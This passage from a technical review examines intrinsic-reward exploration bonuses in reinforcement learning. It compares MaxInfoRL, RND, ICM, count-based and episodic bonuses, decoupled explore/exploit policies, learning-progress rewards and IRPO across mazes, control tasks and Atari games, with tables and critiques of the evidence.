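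The results support a claim about scores and data, but they are weak evidence that training is steadier. Each curve shows the mean and standard error of five runs with different seeds. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, so the runs differed more than the shaded bands suggest. The paper does not analyse this spread separately.

Two further tests suggest that the choice of bonus matters less than having one. When Sukhija and colleagues replaced information gain with a bonus based on random network distillation, the agent did slightly worse but still much better than SAC. They calculated this bonus from the disagreement between several trained networks instead of the usual prediction error, because disagreement worked more reliably. A version that alternates between an exploring policy and an exploiting one also beat SAC and was often as good as the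 main algorithm. On the pendulum, it did better when it kept each policy for at least 32 steps than when it switched at every step, probably because a single exploratory action rarely leads anywhere new.

### When moving costs reward

In the most relevant test, Sukhija and colleagues penalised movement by subtracting K times the size of the action from the reward at each step, on tasks with a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker. Every push lowers the reward immediately, but leads to a gain only if the agent learns to combine many pushes into a useful movement. Until then, doing nothing appears best, so the reward misdirects the agent early in learning. Earlier work had found that even a small penalty can teach ordinary agents to stay still.

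SAC struggled with the penalty, especially on the cart and the walker. MaxInfoRL did best. On the pendulum it covered the possible angles and speeds much faster than SAC, and it effectively solved the swing-up task within 10,000 steps. The two methods that explore first and exploit later also did fairly well, but the researchers had tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand.

SACEIPO failed in this test. It quickly reduced the weight of its bonus to zero and then behaved like a greedy agent. A likely reason is that exploring lowers the score at first, so a rule that protects the score removes the bonus just when the agent needs it. A misleading extrinsic reward can therefore also cause the mechanism that sets β to fail. MaxInfoRL is less vulnerable to this because its rule compares only information gain, although the extrinsic reward still affects it indirectly through the policy.

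The bonus can slow learning where exploration is unnecessary. On a benchmark with a simulated Unitree H1 robot, MaxInfoRL did better than SAC overall but converged slightly later on the standing task. Sukhija and colleagues describe standing as a trivial exploration problem, since the robot only has to stabilise itself.

Training the extra models also increased the time needed for 100,000 steps, from 17 to 39 minutes in one implementation and from 5.6 to 7.3 minutes in a faster one. If the bonus halved the number of steps an agent needed, training would still take slightly longer than without it in the first implementation, but about a third less time in the second. The saving in steps would matter more on a real robot, where each step is slow and causes wear.

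### Removing one reward at a time

These comparisons change how the agent uses a bonus but always keep the task reward. Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021), in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, also removed the bonus and the task reward in turn. Their agent uses active inference, an approach from cognitive science in which an agent plans actions that should lead to preferred observations and also provide information. They score each plan with an extrinsic term for the first aim and an intrinsic term for the second. The intrinsic term is the expected information gain about the hidden state of the world, not about the rules by which the world works.

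The task was again the mountain car. The agent had 200 steps to reach the goal, and Noel and colleagues trained 30 agents of each type:

- With the intrinsic term alone, the agents learned to reach the goal.
- With the extrinsic term alone, they almost never found it.
- With both terms for a few episodes and only the extrinsic term after that, the results split into two groups. Some agents had gathered enough experience to keep succeeding, and the others failed.

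The split in the third condition supports the idea that a bonus helps mainly by getting an agent to its first successes. The study plots the mean and standard deviation of the 30 agents, but the mean can be misleading when runs fall into two groups, because it can be far from nearly every agent's performance.

The first condition is less general than it looks. Noel and colleagues point out that the goal is the rarest state in this task, because the agent reaches it at most once per episode. So an agent that looks for unfamiliar states solves the task as a side effect. The same agent would repeatedly drive off a cliff if the bottom of the cliff were the rarest state.

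In another experiment in the study, an intrinsic term did not always overcome a misleading goal. When the researchers told agents to prefer states near the goal, those that planned 90 steps ahead succeeded, but those that planned 60 steps ahead drove straight at the hill and failed, despite also having the intrinsic term. The shortest successful route takes about 70 steps, so a 60-step plan was too short to show that backing away would lead to the goal. Agents that learned their preferences from the reward solved the task with shorter plans, because the learned preferences included useful states along the way. Better credit assignment solved a problem here that more exploration had not.

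### Sixty Atari games

Researchers often test new exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked whether success there carries over to other games. Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell what had caused an improvement. Ali Taïga and colleagues used the same agent throughout, a strong Q-learning system called Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames, with five runs per setting.

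They tested four bonuses. Two estimate visit counts using the image models CTS and PixelCNN, and the others are random network distillation (RND) and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some of the time, and with noisy networks. Noisy networks use no bonus and explore by adding learned random noise to the agent's weights. The table shows average scores after 200 million frames for Montezuma's Revenge and four other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The last row gives the number of games, out of all 60, in which each method scored higher than ε-greedy.

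| | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
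| Games above ε-greedy | – | 25 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 44 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, all four bonuses raised the score, three of them to around 5,000. The bonuses did not help on the other hard games, and on Gravitar all four did clearly worse than ε-greedy. The table omits two more of these games because the methods hardly differed on them. Every method scored about 34 on Freeway, and none scored above zero on Pitfall!

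Across all 60 games, no bonus beat ε-greedy in more than 25. RND won 25, lost 34 and tied one, a result that could easily arise by chance if RND made no difference. CTS counts won 18 and lost 41, which is unlikely to be chance, so this bonus probably hurt performance in more games than it improved it. Noisy networks beat ε-greedy in 44, which shows that better exploration could still improve Rainbow.

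The bonuses produced large gains on some games and large losses on others, which the averages don't show. On Tennis, the two count-based bonuses raised the score from about 0 to 23. On Up'n Down, ε-greedy scored 38,976, while the four bonuses scored between 14,959 and 24,751. On Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. Ali Taïga and colleagues expected bonuses to help in hard games and hurt somewhat in easy ones, but found no such pattern.

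The amount of training also affects the comparison. On Private Eye, PixelCNN counts scored 26,765 and ε-greedy 12,285 after 100 million frames, but after 200 million ε-greedy led by 26,039 to 12,211. With only five runs per game, some of this reversal may be due to chance.

Longer training did little to improve the bonuses' results on hard games. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored 2,790 points after 50 million frames and 5,189 after 100 million, but gained only 10 more by 200 million. The researchers then trained for a billion frames on the hard games and on a small set of mostly easy ones. All methods continued to improve on the easy games. On the hard ones, most scores levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge gained from the longer training. This may be because the bonus fades before the agent has found a way forward, leaving it with too little random exploration to make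 further progress.

The researchers tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then used the same settings for every game, which could have affected the results. To check this, they retuned CTS and RND on five other games. Scores improved on some of these, but the overall result stayed the same.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays surprising transitions more often, so it can learn a lot from one lucky reward without returning to the same place. This might also explain why Burda and colleagues found gains in four of five sparse games with PPO, which does not replay old experience. If so, a bonus adds less as the learning algorithm improves. This does not explain the results on Pitfall!, where random exploration and all the bonuses failed.

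### Bonuses that start afresh in each episode

The bonuses in this comparison measure novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. This works better in Atari games, where the rooms stay the same from one episode to the next, than in procedurally generated environments, which change each episode. After thousands of mazes, every corridor looks familiar, so the bonus fades even though the agent has not yet explored the maze it is in.

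An episodic bonus resets every episode. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a comparison that found that episodic bonuses matter more than lifetime ones in generated environments such as MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The Atari results therefore do not settle whether bonuses are useful in general.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two such bonuses alongside an agent without one. The first, E3B, rewards observations whose features differ from those seen earlier in the episode. In a simple grid, it behaves much like 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier visits to a cell in the same episode. The second, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, but only the first time it reaches the less familiar state in the episode.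 Both bonuses depend on where the agent has been, so an agent without memory cannot predict them from its current observation.

E3B resets its bonus every episode, so an agent still receives it for visiting the same cells in the thousandth episode. E3B therefore lacks the safeguard of a bonus that fades with experience, and the theory of such bonuses does not apply to it. Neither E3B nor NovelD has the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so an agent could keep taking detours through the maze after it has learned where the goal is.

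Another objection, from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is that many episodic bonuses are high for random or uninformative states early in an episode, when the agent has little to compare its observations with. The agent then wastes experience on those states. The paper's method instead rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions are improving. On Montezuma's Revenge this bonus faded gradually and the agent kept reaching new states. This result concerns coverage, and Ali Taïga and colleagues give good reason not to generalise from Montezuma's Revenge to other games.

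*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another way to make unfamiliar actions attractive before the agent has collected a bonus for them. It uses the errors of an ensemble to raise the estimated values of actions, whereas Störck and colleagues raise the values of randomly chosen states. The method also runs on Atari.

### How the best bonus depends on the environment

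In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues systematically varied the structure of the environment, using a program they wrote to generate worlds of about 100 states, made of corridors and rooms. Some rooms are sinks, with many one-way routes leading in. Others are sources, with many routes leading out, and in some rooms actions have random results. The agents learned a model of their world by counting transitions, and used it to plan for one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty (how rarely the agent has visited a state), surprise and information gain.

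Information gain was usually the best reward for discovering every state and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. But the ranking changed with the environment. In worlds with a sink, trying every unknown action keeps sending the agent back to the sink, so novelty was better for discovery. When the researchers rearranged a single long corridor into a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards for discovery to one of the worst, because an agent rewarded for reaching new states rather than trying new actions can follow one branch and miss the others. Agents rewarded for surprise spent much of their time in the room with random transitions.

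The researchers also measured how quickly each agent found an extrinsic reward, in 135 types of world. They tested three situations:

- If the reward was there from the start, information gain did best on average.
- If the reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location, information gain was again best, because the agent could plan a route with its accurate model.
- If the reward appeared after 2,000 steps without any announcement, novelty did best.

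The third result occurs because an agent that seeks information gain has little left to learn by step 2,000, so its bonus is close to zero and it behaves increasingly like a random agent. The novelty reward in this study does not fade, because it is minus the logarithm of the share of visits a state has received. In a world with 100 equally visited states, it stays at about 4.6, and it rises for any state the agent neglects. A fading bonus is safer when the task is fixed, but it leaves the agent unprepared if the task changes.

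A weighted sum of the two, with three quarters of the weight on information gain, came close to the best single reward in all three situations. But the study scales its scores from 0 for the best reward in each type of world to 1 for the worst, so they don't show whether the difference was ten steps or several hundred. The agents also remembered their counts perfectly and could plan exactly, unlike an agent that learns from images.

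A theoretical example shows how a novelty bonus can draw an agent away from useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that observes one of four labels at each step. The agent can perform an inspection, after which it sees almost only the label 0, or it can keep a display active that continues to show more of the labels. The bonus for a label is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has appeared. The paper proves that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

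This happens because a count-based bonus adds up to more when visits are spread over more labels. If the display showed each of the four labels 16 times in 64 steps, the bonuses would total about 26.7, compared with about 16.4 for a sequence with 62 zeros and one each of two other labels. The display's greater variety does not make it informative about the world.

### Noise in the reward itself

Simulations are well suited to studying misleading rewards because a researcher can corrupt the reward the agent learns from, score the agent on the true reward, and repeat the experiment as often as needed. But simulations cannot show how often real tasks resemble the nine-room maze, where a bonus was essential, or the many Atari games where it was not.

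These studies add randomness to observations, transitions or actions, but not to the reward. Noel and colleagues added noise to the car's observations, and the agents with noisy observations did briefly worse than the others, then just as well. Gruaz and colleagues made some transitions random. Ali Taïga and colleagues had the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In all three cases, the reward still correctly reflects what happened.

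The nearest exception is a brief test in *VIME*, which added Gaussian noise to the reward to see whether it would help agents explore. The noise did not improve performance. *VIME* does not report how agents with its bonus perform when the reward is noisy. Wang and colleagues trained agents on corrupted rewards, including on Atari, but tested a correction to the reward rather than an exploration bonus.

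A direct test would need four groups of agents, one for each combination of noisy or clean reward and intrinsic bonus or no bonus. If the bonus protects against noise, it should raise the score more when the reward is noisy than when it is clean. The theory predicts this benefit only for errors that average to zero, so the experiment should also include systematic errors. The results should include the spread between seeds as well as the score.

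MaxInfoRL would be a natural candidate because its models predict the reward as well as the next state, but its fixed noise setting could make it overestimate the information gained from noisy rewards. The information-gain formula divides the models' uncertainty by the variance of the noise, and Sukhija and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to 0.001 instead of estimating it. This worked well in their experiments, which had no added reward noise. If the reward noise actually had a standard deviation of 0.1, and disagreement between the models fell as it would for a simple average, the variance between models would be 0.0001 after 100 observations of the same action. The bonus for the reward prediction would then be log(1 + 0.0001/0.000001), or about 4.6, while the true information gain would be only 0.005. The agent would keep returning to noisy rewards long after it had learned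 their average.

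## Experiments in which the intrinsic reward causes instability

An intrinsic reward can destabilise training even when the extrinsic reward is accurate. Experiments point to three causes: the intrinsic reward changes while the agent is learning from it, the model that computes it may be only partly trained, and some intrinsic rewards draw the agent to randomness it can never learn to predict.

### A bonus that keeps changing

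A count-based bonus is 1 for the first visit to a state and 0.1 for the hundredth, so a value estimate that was right early in training is wrong later. Designers also have to choose the bonus's weight β and how fast it fades. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, 2022) measured how much these choices matter. They added five kinds of bonus to PPO and to A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, and trained each agent for 100,000 episodes with five random seeds.

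One of their tests was DeepSea, where searching for unfamiliar states leads the agent towards the treasure. They designed the other, Hallway, so that exploring conflicts with scoring. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and can move left, move right or stay. The goal is 10, 20 or 30 cells away, and in some versions the corridor continues for the same distance beyond it. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal the first time and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. It loses 0.01 each time it moves right or stays, and an episode lasts twice as many steps as there are cells to the goal.

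The best policy is to walk to the goal and stand still, which gives a return of 3.4 in Hallway 30-0, where there are 30 cells before the goal and none after it. Standing on the goal gives a reward of about 0.09 per step, but with β = 1 the count-based bonus for entering a cell is larger than that until the agent has visited the cell about 120 times.

The table shows returns averaged over all evaluations during training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise these averages. RIDE is a bonus for actions that change the state a lot. The last four rows show results for Schäfer and colleagues' remedy.

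| | DeepSea 10 | DeepSea 14 | DeepSea 24 | Hallway 30-0 | Hallway 30-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| A2C, counts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.11 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| A2C, ICM | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| A2C, RND | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| A2C, RIDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Decoupled A2C, counts | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
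| Decoupled A2C, ICM | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Decoupled PPO, counts | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.63 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Decoupled DQN, counts | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

On DeepSea with 14 rows, an agent moving at random would find the treasure about six times in 100,000 episodes. A2C without a bonus scored 0.00, probably because the small penalties for moving right had taught it to move left. A count-based bonus raised the score to 0.94. With 10 rows, A2C solved the task without a bonus, but two of the bonuses made it fail, with RND cutting the average score from 0.93 to 0.06 and RIDE cutting it to zero.

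On Hallway 30-0, the count-based bonus lowered the average from 0.28 to −0.33, which means that the agents mostly incurred step penalties without reaching the goal. An agent that spread its steps evenly over the corridor would visit each cell 10,000 times within about 5,000 episodes, and after that the bonus would be smaller than the step penalty. But the average stayed below zero for most of the 100,000 episodes, so the harm seems to have continued after the bonus had shrunk.

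The prediction-error bonus, ICM, raised the average score on the same task to 1.16 but also widened the spread between seeds, and only a minority of runs did well. In ICM's best evaluation, the five runs averaged 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1.50. Without a bonus, the best evaluation averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The ICM figures are consistent with two runs that got the perfect score of 3.4, two that reached the goal and then stepped back and forth beside it (0.55), and one that scored zero.

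### Sensitivity to weight and decay

Schäfer and colleagues then varied β from 0.01 to 100 on the easier versions of both tasks:

| β | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10, A2C with counts | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| DeepSea 10, decoupled A2C | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
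| Hallway 10-10, A2C with counts | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Hallway 10-10, decoupled A2C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A2C with counts worked at weights from 0.25 to 2 on both tasks and broke down at 10. Other bonuses worked over a narrower range of weights. With RND on DeepSea, A2C averaged 0.92 at a weight of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.00 at 0.5. RIDE's results hardly depended on its weight, averaging 0.85 on Hallway and 0.00 on DeepSea at all nine weights, so insensitivity to the weight does not guarantee good performance.

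The rate at which the bonus decays mattered as much. ICM's bonus fades as its prediction network learns, so the network's learning rate determines how fast the bonus fades. On DeepSea, A2C with ICM averaged 0.96 at a learning rate of 10⁻³, 0.38 at 10⁻⁶ and zero at 10⁻⁸, where the bonus hardly faded.

For counts, the researchers changed how much each visit adds to N. If the bonus is exactly 1/√N, counting each visit as 0.01 has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. On DeepSea, however, counting each visit as 0.01 gave an average of 0.08, while multiplying β by ten gave 0.47. Either the code differs from the formula or averages over five runs vary widely by chance.

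*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another option, shrinking β on a schedule, but the schedule must also be tuned. Schäfer and colleagues point out that a large search for good settings is itself a form of exploration. If researchers try dozens of settings and report only the best, the search may have led the agent to the solution, and the reported sample efficiency leaves out the samples used in the failed runs. MaxInfoRL avoids some of this search by setting the weight automatically.

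*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* proves that, in a simplified task where the agent reproduces a dictated sequence, the intrinsic bonus does not change which policies are best, whatever its weight. Each further correct symbol raises the task reward and can only add to the total bonus, so the two never conflict. The proof does not cover how steadily an agent learns these policies.

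### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

To remedy this, Schäfer and colleagues train two policies. The exploring policy learns from r_ext + β r_int and collects all the data. The exploiting policy learns from the same data with r_ext alone and is the one evaluated. The intrinsic reward therefore affects the exploiting policy's training data but not its objective.

The second policy has to learn from another policy's actions, which brings its own instability. The actor-critic versions correct for the mismatch by multiplying each update by

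ρ = π_exploit(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

If the exploiting policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploring policy takes it 1% of the time, ρ is 90, and a single sample can dominate an update. On DeepSea with 14 rows, some sudden drops in the return coincided with unstable values of ρ. Limiting ρ gave similar results. A third version uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which does not need to correct with ρ.

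The decoupled agents coped much better with heavy bonuses, as the table of weights shows. On DeepSea 24, Hallway 20-0 and Hallway 30-30, they reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. But they had the highest average return outright in only two of the 11 tasks. On DeepSea 20, the best decoupled agent averaged 0.42, while A2C with counts averaged 0.74. The decoupled DQN did well on DeepSea but learned almost nothing on Hallway at the standard weight.

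Decoupled PPO with count-based intrinsic rewards was erratic on DeepSea. It averaged 0.92 with 14 rows, −0.01 with 20 and 0.63 with 24, although the researchers had tuned its settings on the 20-row version.

They also tried adding a penalty for divergence between the two policies. In short runs with three seeds, this kept the policies close and reduced swings in the return. Its effect on sensitivity was mixed. On Hallway with β = 4, the penalty raised the average from 0.67 to 0.83, but on DeepSea with β = 10 it lowered the average from 0.93 to 0.74. The penalty also has its own weights to set.

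### A reward model that learns alongside the policy

ICM and RND compute their bonuses with neural networks that start out untrained. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when such a network and the policy depend on each other. In one task, an agent in a grid of four rooms receives one of 128 labels at the start of each episode. It has to move so as to reveal the label to a second network, the discriminator, which sees only where the agent ends up. The reward depends on q, the probability that the discriminator gives to the right label. An agent that masters this task has learned a set of distinct skills without any extrinsic reward.

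At first the discriminator cannot tell the labels apart, so the reward is mostly noise and the policy learns little from it. The agent then moves in much the same way whatever its label, so the discriminator also learns little.

Li and colleagues measured how much this noise harms learning on a task in which an agent identifies a handwritten digit by moving a small window over a cluttered image. The discriminator in this task learns from the dataset's labels, so the reward is not strictly intrinsic, but the same loop arises. When they replaced the learning discriminator with a frozen copy from a finished run, the agents learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Everything else was the same, so the gap reflects the noise in the reward. The frozen copy only approximates a perfect discriminator, and getting one requires a finished run, so this is a diagnostic test rather than a remedy.

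### Why a logarithm amplifies the noise

The usual reward in such tasks is log q − log p, where p is the probability of guessing the label by chance. Li and colleagues replace it with q − p. If q* is the probability a perfect discriminator would give, the error is δ = q − q*, which they assume is zero on average. Measurements on the digit task support this assumption, except at the very start of training.

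The linear reward passes the error on unchanged, so its average error is zero and its variance is that of δ. The logarithm bends the error. Its average error and its variance are approximately

−E[δ²] / (2q*²)  and  Var(δ)/q*² + Var(δ²)/(4q*⁴)

Both grow quickly as q* shrinks, so the noise is worst early in training and in tasks with many labels.

Take the task with 128 labels, where p = 0.0078. Suppose that a perfect discriminator would give the right label a probability of 0.02, while the one in training gives 0.005 or 0.035, equally often:

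| | True reward | Noisy rewards | Average | Noise as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.94 | −0.45 or 1.50 | 0.53 | 20% |
| Linear | 0.012 | −0.003 or 0.027 | 0.012 | 1.5% |

The last column shows the standard deviation of the noise divided by the difference between the rewards for certainty and for chance. The logarithmic reward understates the true value by almost half. It also gives the agent a large penalty in half the cases, even though the agent's behaviour revealed more than chance.

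The linear reward is no clearer in this one situation, since its noise (0.015) is larger than its signal (0.012). It still helps because low-confidence discriminator outputs have little effect compared with the large rewards for behaviour the discriminator identifies reliably. Li and colleagues also tried q⁶, which suppresses low probabilities even more strongly, but it did worse than the linear reward because it discarded useful differences as well as noise.

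They also clip the reward at zero, reasoning that the agent's behaviour should rarely make the right label less likely than chance. Clipping reduces noise but adds a small bias. In the example, −0.003 becomes 0, which raises the average from 0.012 to 0.014.

The clipped linear reward learned fastest and scored highest on digit recognition and on a task in which a robot counts partly hidden objects. On skill discovery, it did far better than the clipped logarithmic reward and matched DISDAIN, which trains several discriminators and adds a bonus for their disagreement. The agent learned to reach every state with the linear reward but mostly stayed in the first room with the logarithmic one. Clipping alone increased the number of skills learned with the linear reward by about 23, out of a possible 103. With the frozen discriminator, the linear, logarithmic and accuracy-based rewards performed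 similarly on the digit task, which supports the explanation that the linear reward helps by reducing noise.

Li and colleagues measure stability by the spread between runs, which was small with the clipped linear reward. But they ran each setting only three times, too few to estimate the spread well. The analysis also covers only discriminators that choose between labels, so it does not extend directly to ICM or RND, whose networks predict continuous quantities.

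### The noisy TV

Even a perfect model cannot predict a random screen, so training the reward model better does not solve the noisy TV problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that, for every discount factor below 1, the policies that maximise a reward for surprise are exactly those that skip the informative inspection and choose the random display. A better learning algorithm would therefore only find these policies more reliably.

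Some experiments use a noisy screen that is always on, and others use one that the agent can switch on itself. ICM's features can leave out the first kind but not the second. ICM learns its features by predicting the agent's actions, and the sudden appearance of a random picture reveals which button the agent pressed, so the features come to represent the picture.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested this in a version of Mountain Car with no guiding reward. An extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows what share of 100 regions of the state space each method visited, averaged over five seeds.

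| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

With noise added, prediction error went from one of the best bonuses to the worst. Disagreement between models was affected much less, as the theory of information gain suggests, but it still lost a third of its coverage. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method the paper proposes, lost the least. However, without noise it covered less than disagreement, and with noise its lead was small compared with its standard deviation of 14.6 points between runs. Disagreement was steadier by that measure, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points.

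### Rewarding progress instead of error

Learning Progress Monitoring uses two models to measure how much the agent's predictions improve. The first, f, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the agent updates it at regular intervals. The second, g, predicts how large the error of f would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r_int = g(o, a) − log MSE

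where o is the observation and MSE is the mean squared error of the current prediction. If the error model expects a log error of log 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. For a random screen, the expected and actual errors are equal on average, so the reward averages to zero. Single rewards still fluctuate, because some random pictures are harder to predict than others.

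Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns as much reward as halving a large one. An agent could therefore keep earning rewards for refining predictions that are already good enough.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that if the log-likelihood of the data is −c log MSE plus a constant, an idealised version of this reward is at least the information gain divided by c. It also proves that the reward is zero when the gain is zero, and that the reverse holds under a further condition. The paper calls the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this overstates the result, because the lower bound allows the reward to be much larger than the gain.

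Suppose c = 1, the agent considers two models equally likely, and one model's error is e¹⁰ times the other's. The idealised reward is then 5, and the information gain is just under log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the ratio is e²⁰ instead, the reward doubles to 10 but the information gain barely changes.

The paper also argues that the error model is necessary. Without it, the agent would compare the current error with that of a single older model, and the reward could be negative even though the agent had learned something. The proof requires an older model that fits the new data better than the updated one. That case cannot occur if the updated model is the best possible fit, as the paper assumes in practice. The better reason for using the error model is practical, because an average of past errors is less noisy than a single error.

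The experiments use progressively harder settings. In the first, the agent sees images of handwritten digits. A 0 always leads to the same image, while a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for learning progress fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 steps. AMA, a competing method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave different rewards for the two transitions along the way. EDT, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode, stayed higher for the random digits throughout.

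The second setting is a three-room maze with 2,176 states, which the agent sees through a camera. Without noise, EDT reached the most states (1,276). Learning progress reached the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). The paper reports that learning progress averaged 1,348 states over the three conditions, so it must have reached about 1,269 without noise. Random pixels on a wall should not help an agent explore, so the 165 extra states suggest considerable variation between runs. The average lead over the second-best method was only 95 states.

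On Atari games, idle actions again brought up random photographs. Learning progress had the best score in four of six comparisons. With the noise, its score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man. EME, another bonus, had the best score on Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it. These tests compare bonuses only with one another. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that four bonuses all did worse than ε-greedy exploration on Up'n Down, so robustness to noise on that game doesn't show that a bonus is worth using.

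### Subtracting what the agent already plans to learn

The results for ensemble disagreement suggest another route. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from disagreement and correct for the double counting that occurs when a plan visits the same uncertain place more than once. Their reward for each step of a plan is

r_int = log(disagreement + noise − part explained by earlier steps)

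In the Gaussian example with a model variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the intrinsic reward is log 5 = 1.61 for the first visit and log(5 − 4²/5) = log 1.8 = 0.59 for the second. Each is twice the exact information gain for that observation, so the correction removes the double counting.

The researchers compared this reward with six others on 12 tasks, with five seeds each, using the same underlying agent. In small grid worlds where an action triggered random noise, RND, ICM and the other methods without an ensemble almost stopped succeeding. The new reward and Plan2Explore, an older method based on disagreement, kept succeeding throughout training. Without noise, APT, which rewards the agent for spreading out over many states, had about twice as many successes as the new reward on one of the mazes. As with learning progress, protection against noise can reduce performance when there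 is no noise.

The agents in this study trained on the intrinsic reward alone, so the results show which bonuses lead agents to collect useful experience, but not which ones would distort a task if combined with an extrinsic reward.

### Using intrinsic rewards only to find a direction

Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO) avoids the sum r_ext + β r_int. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) argue that the sum makes credit assignment harder, because large or changing bonuses can mask the extrinsic reward, so the agent may not detect that it has completed the task. They also show that using the extrinsic reward alone is no better when it is very rare, because the policy gradient then shrinks towards zero.

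Each round of IRPO starts with a base policy with parameters θ. The algorithm makes one copy for each of several intrinsic rewards and trains each copy on its own reward for a few updates, five in the main experiments. These exploring copies travel further than the base policy and may find the goal. The algorithm then measures how the extrinsic return of each copy would change if its starting point θ changed, and moves θ accordingly:

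∇_θ J_ext(θ̃) = (∂θ̃/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_θ̃ J_ext(θ̃)

Here θ̃ denotes a copy's parameters after its updates, and J_ext is the copy's expected extrinsic return. The first factor comes from the chain rule and describes how the initial parameters affect the updated ones. Copies with higher extrinsic returns have more weight in the sum.

In a one-parameter version of an illustration in the paper, let the extrinsic return be −θ², which is highest at 0, and the intrinsic return −(θ + 2)², which is highest at −2. With a step size of 0.1, each exploring update reduces the distance to −2 by a fifth, so 33% of it remains after five updates. IRPO moves the base policy to θ = 4.1, from which five updates towards −2 end at 0, the extrinsic optimum. The base policy is poor, but the algorithm's final output is the exploring copy. The intrinsic reward limits which policies the algorithm can reach, although it does not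 change the measure of success. IRPO cannot find the best policy if no starting point leads to it in five updates.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes an earlier method that still trains the policy on the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, but also learns the intrinsic reward. It updates the intrinsic reward's parameters only to increase the extrinsic return. Both methods evaluate an intrinsic reward by its effect on the task.

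Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine maze and robot tasks with ten seeds each. IRPO had the best final performance in seven and roughly tied with one or two other methods in the rest, usually with narrow confidence intervals. The learning curves include the experience needed to construct the intrinsic rewards. Simpler methods without a bonus, such as PPO, needed fewer samples in several environments, though in three of these they levelled off at much lower scores.

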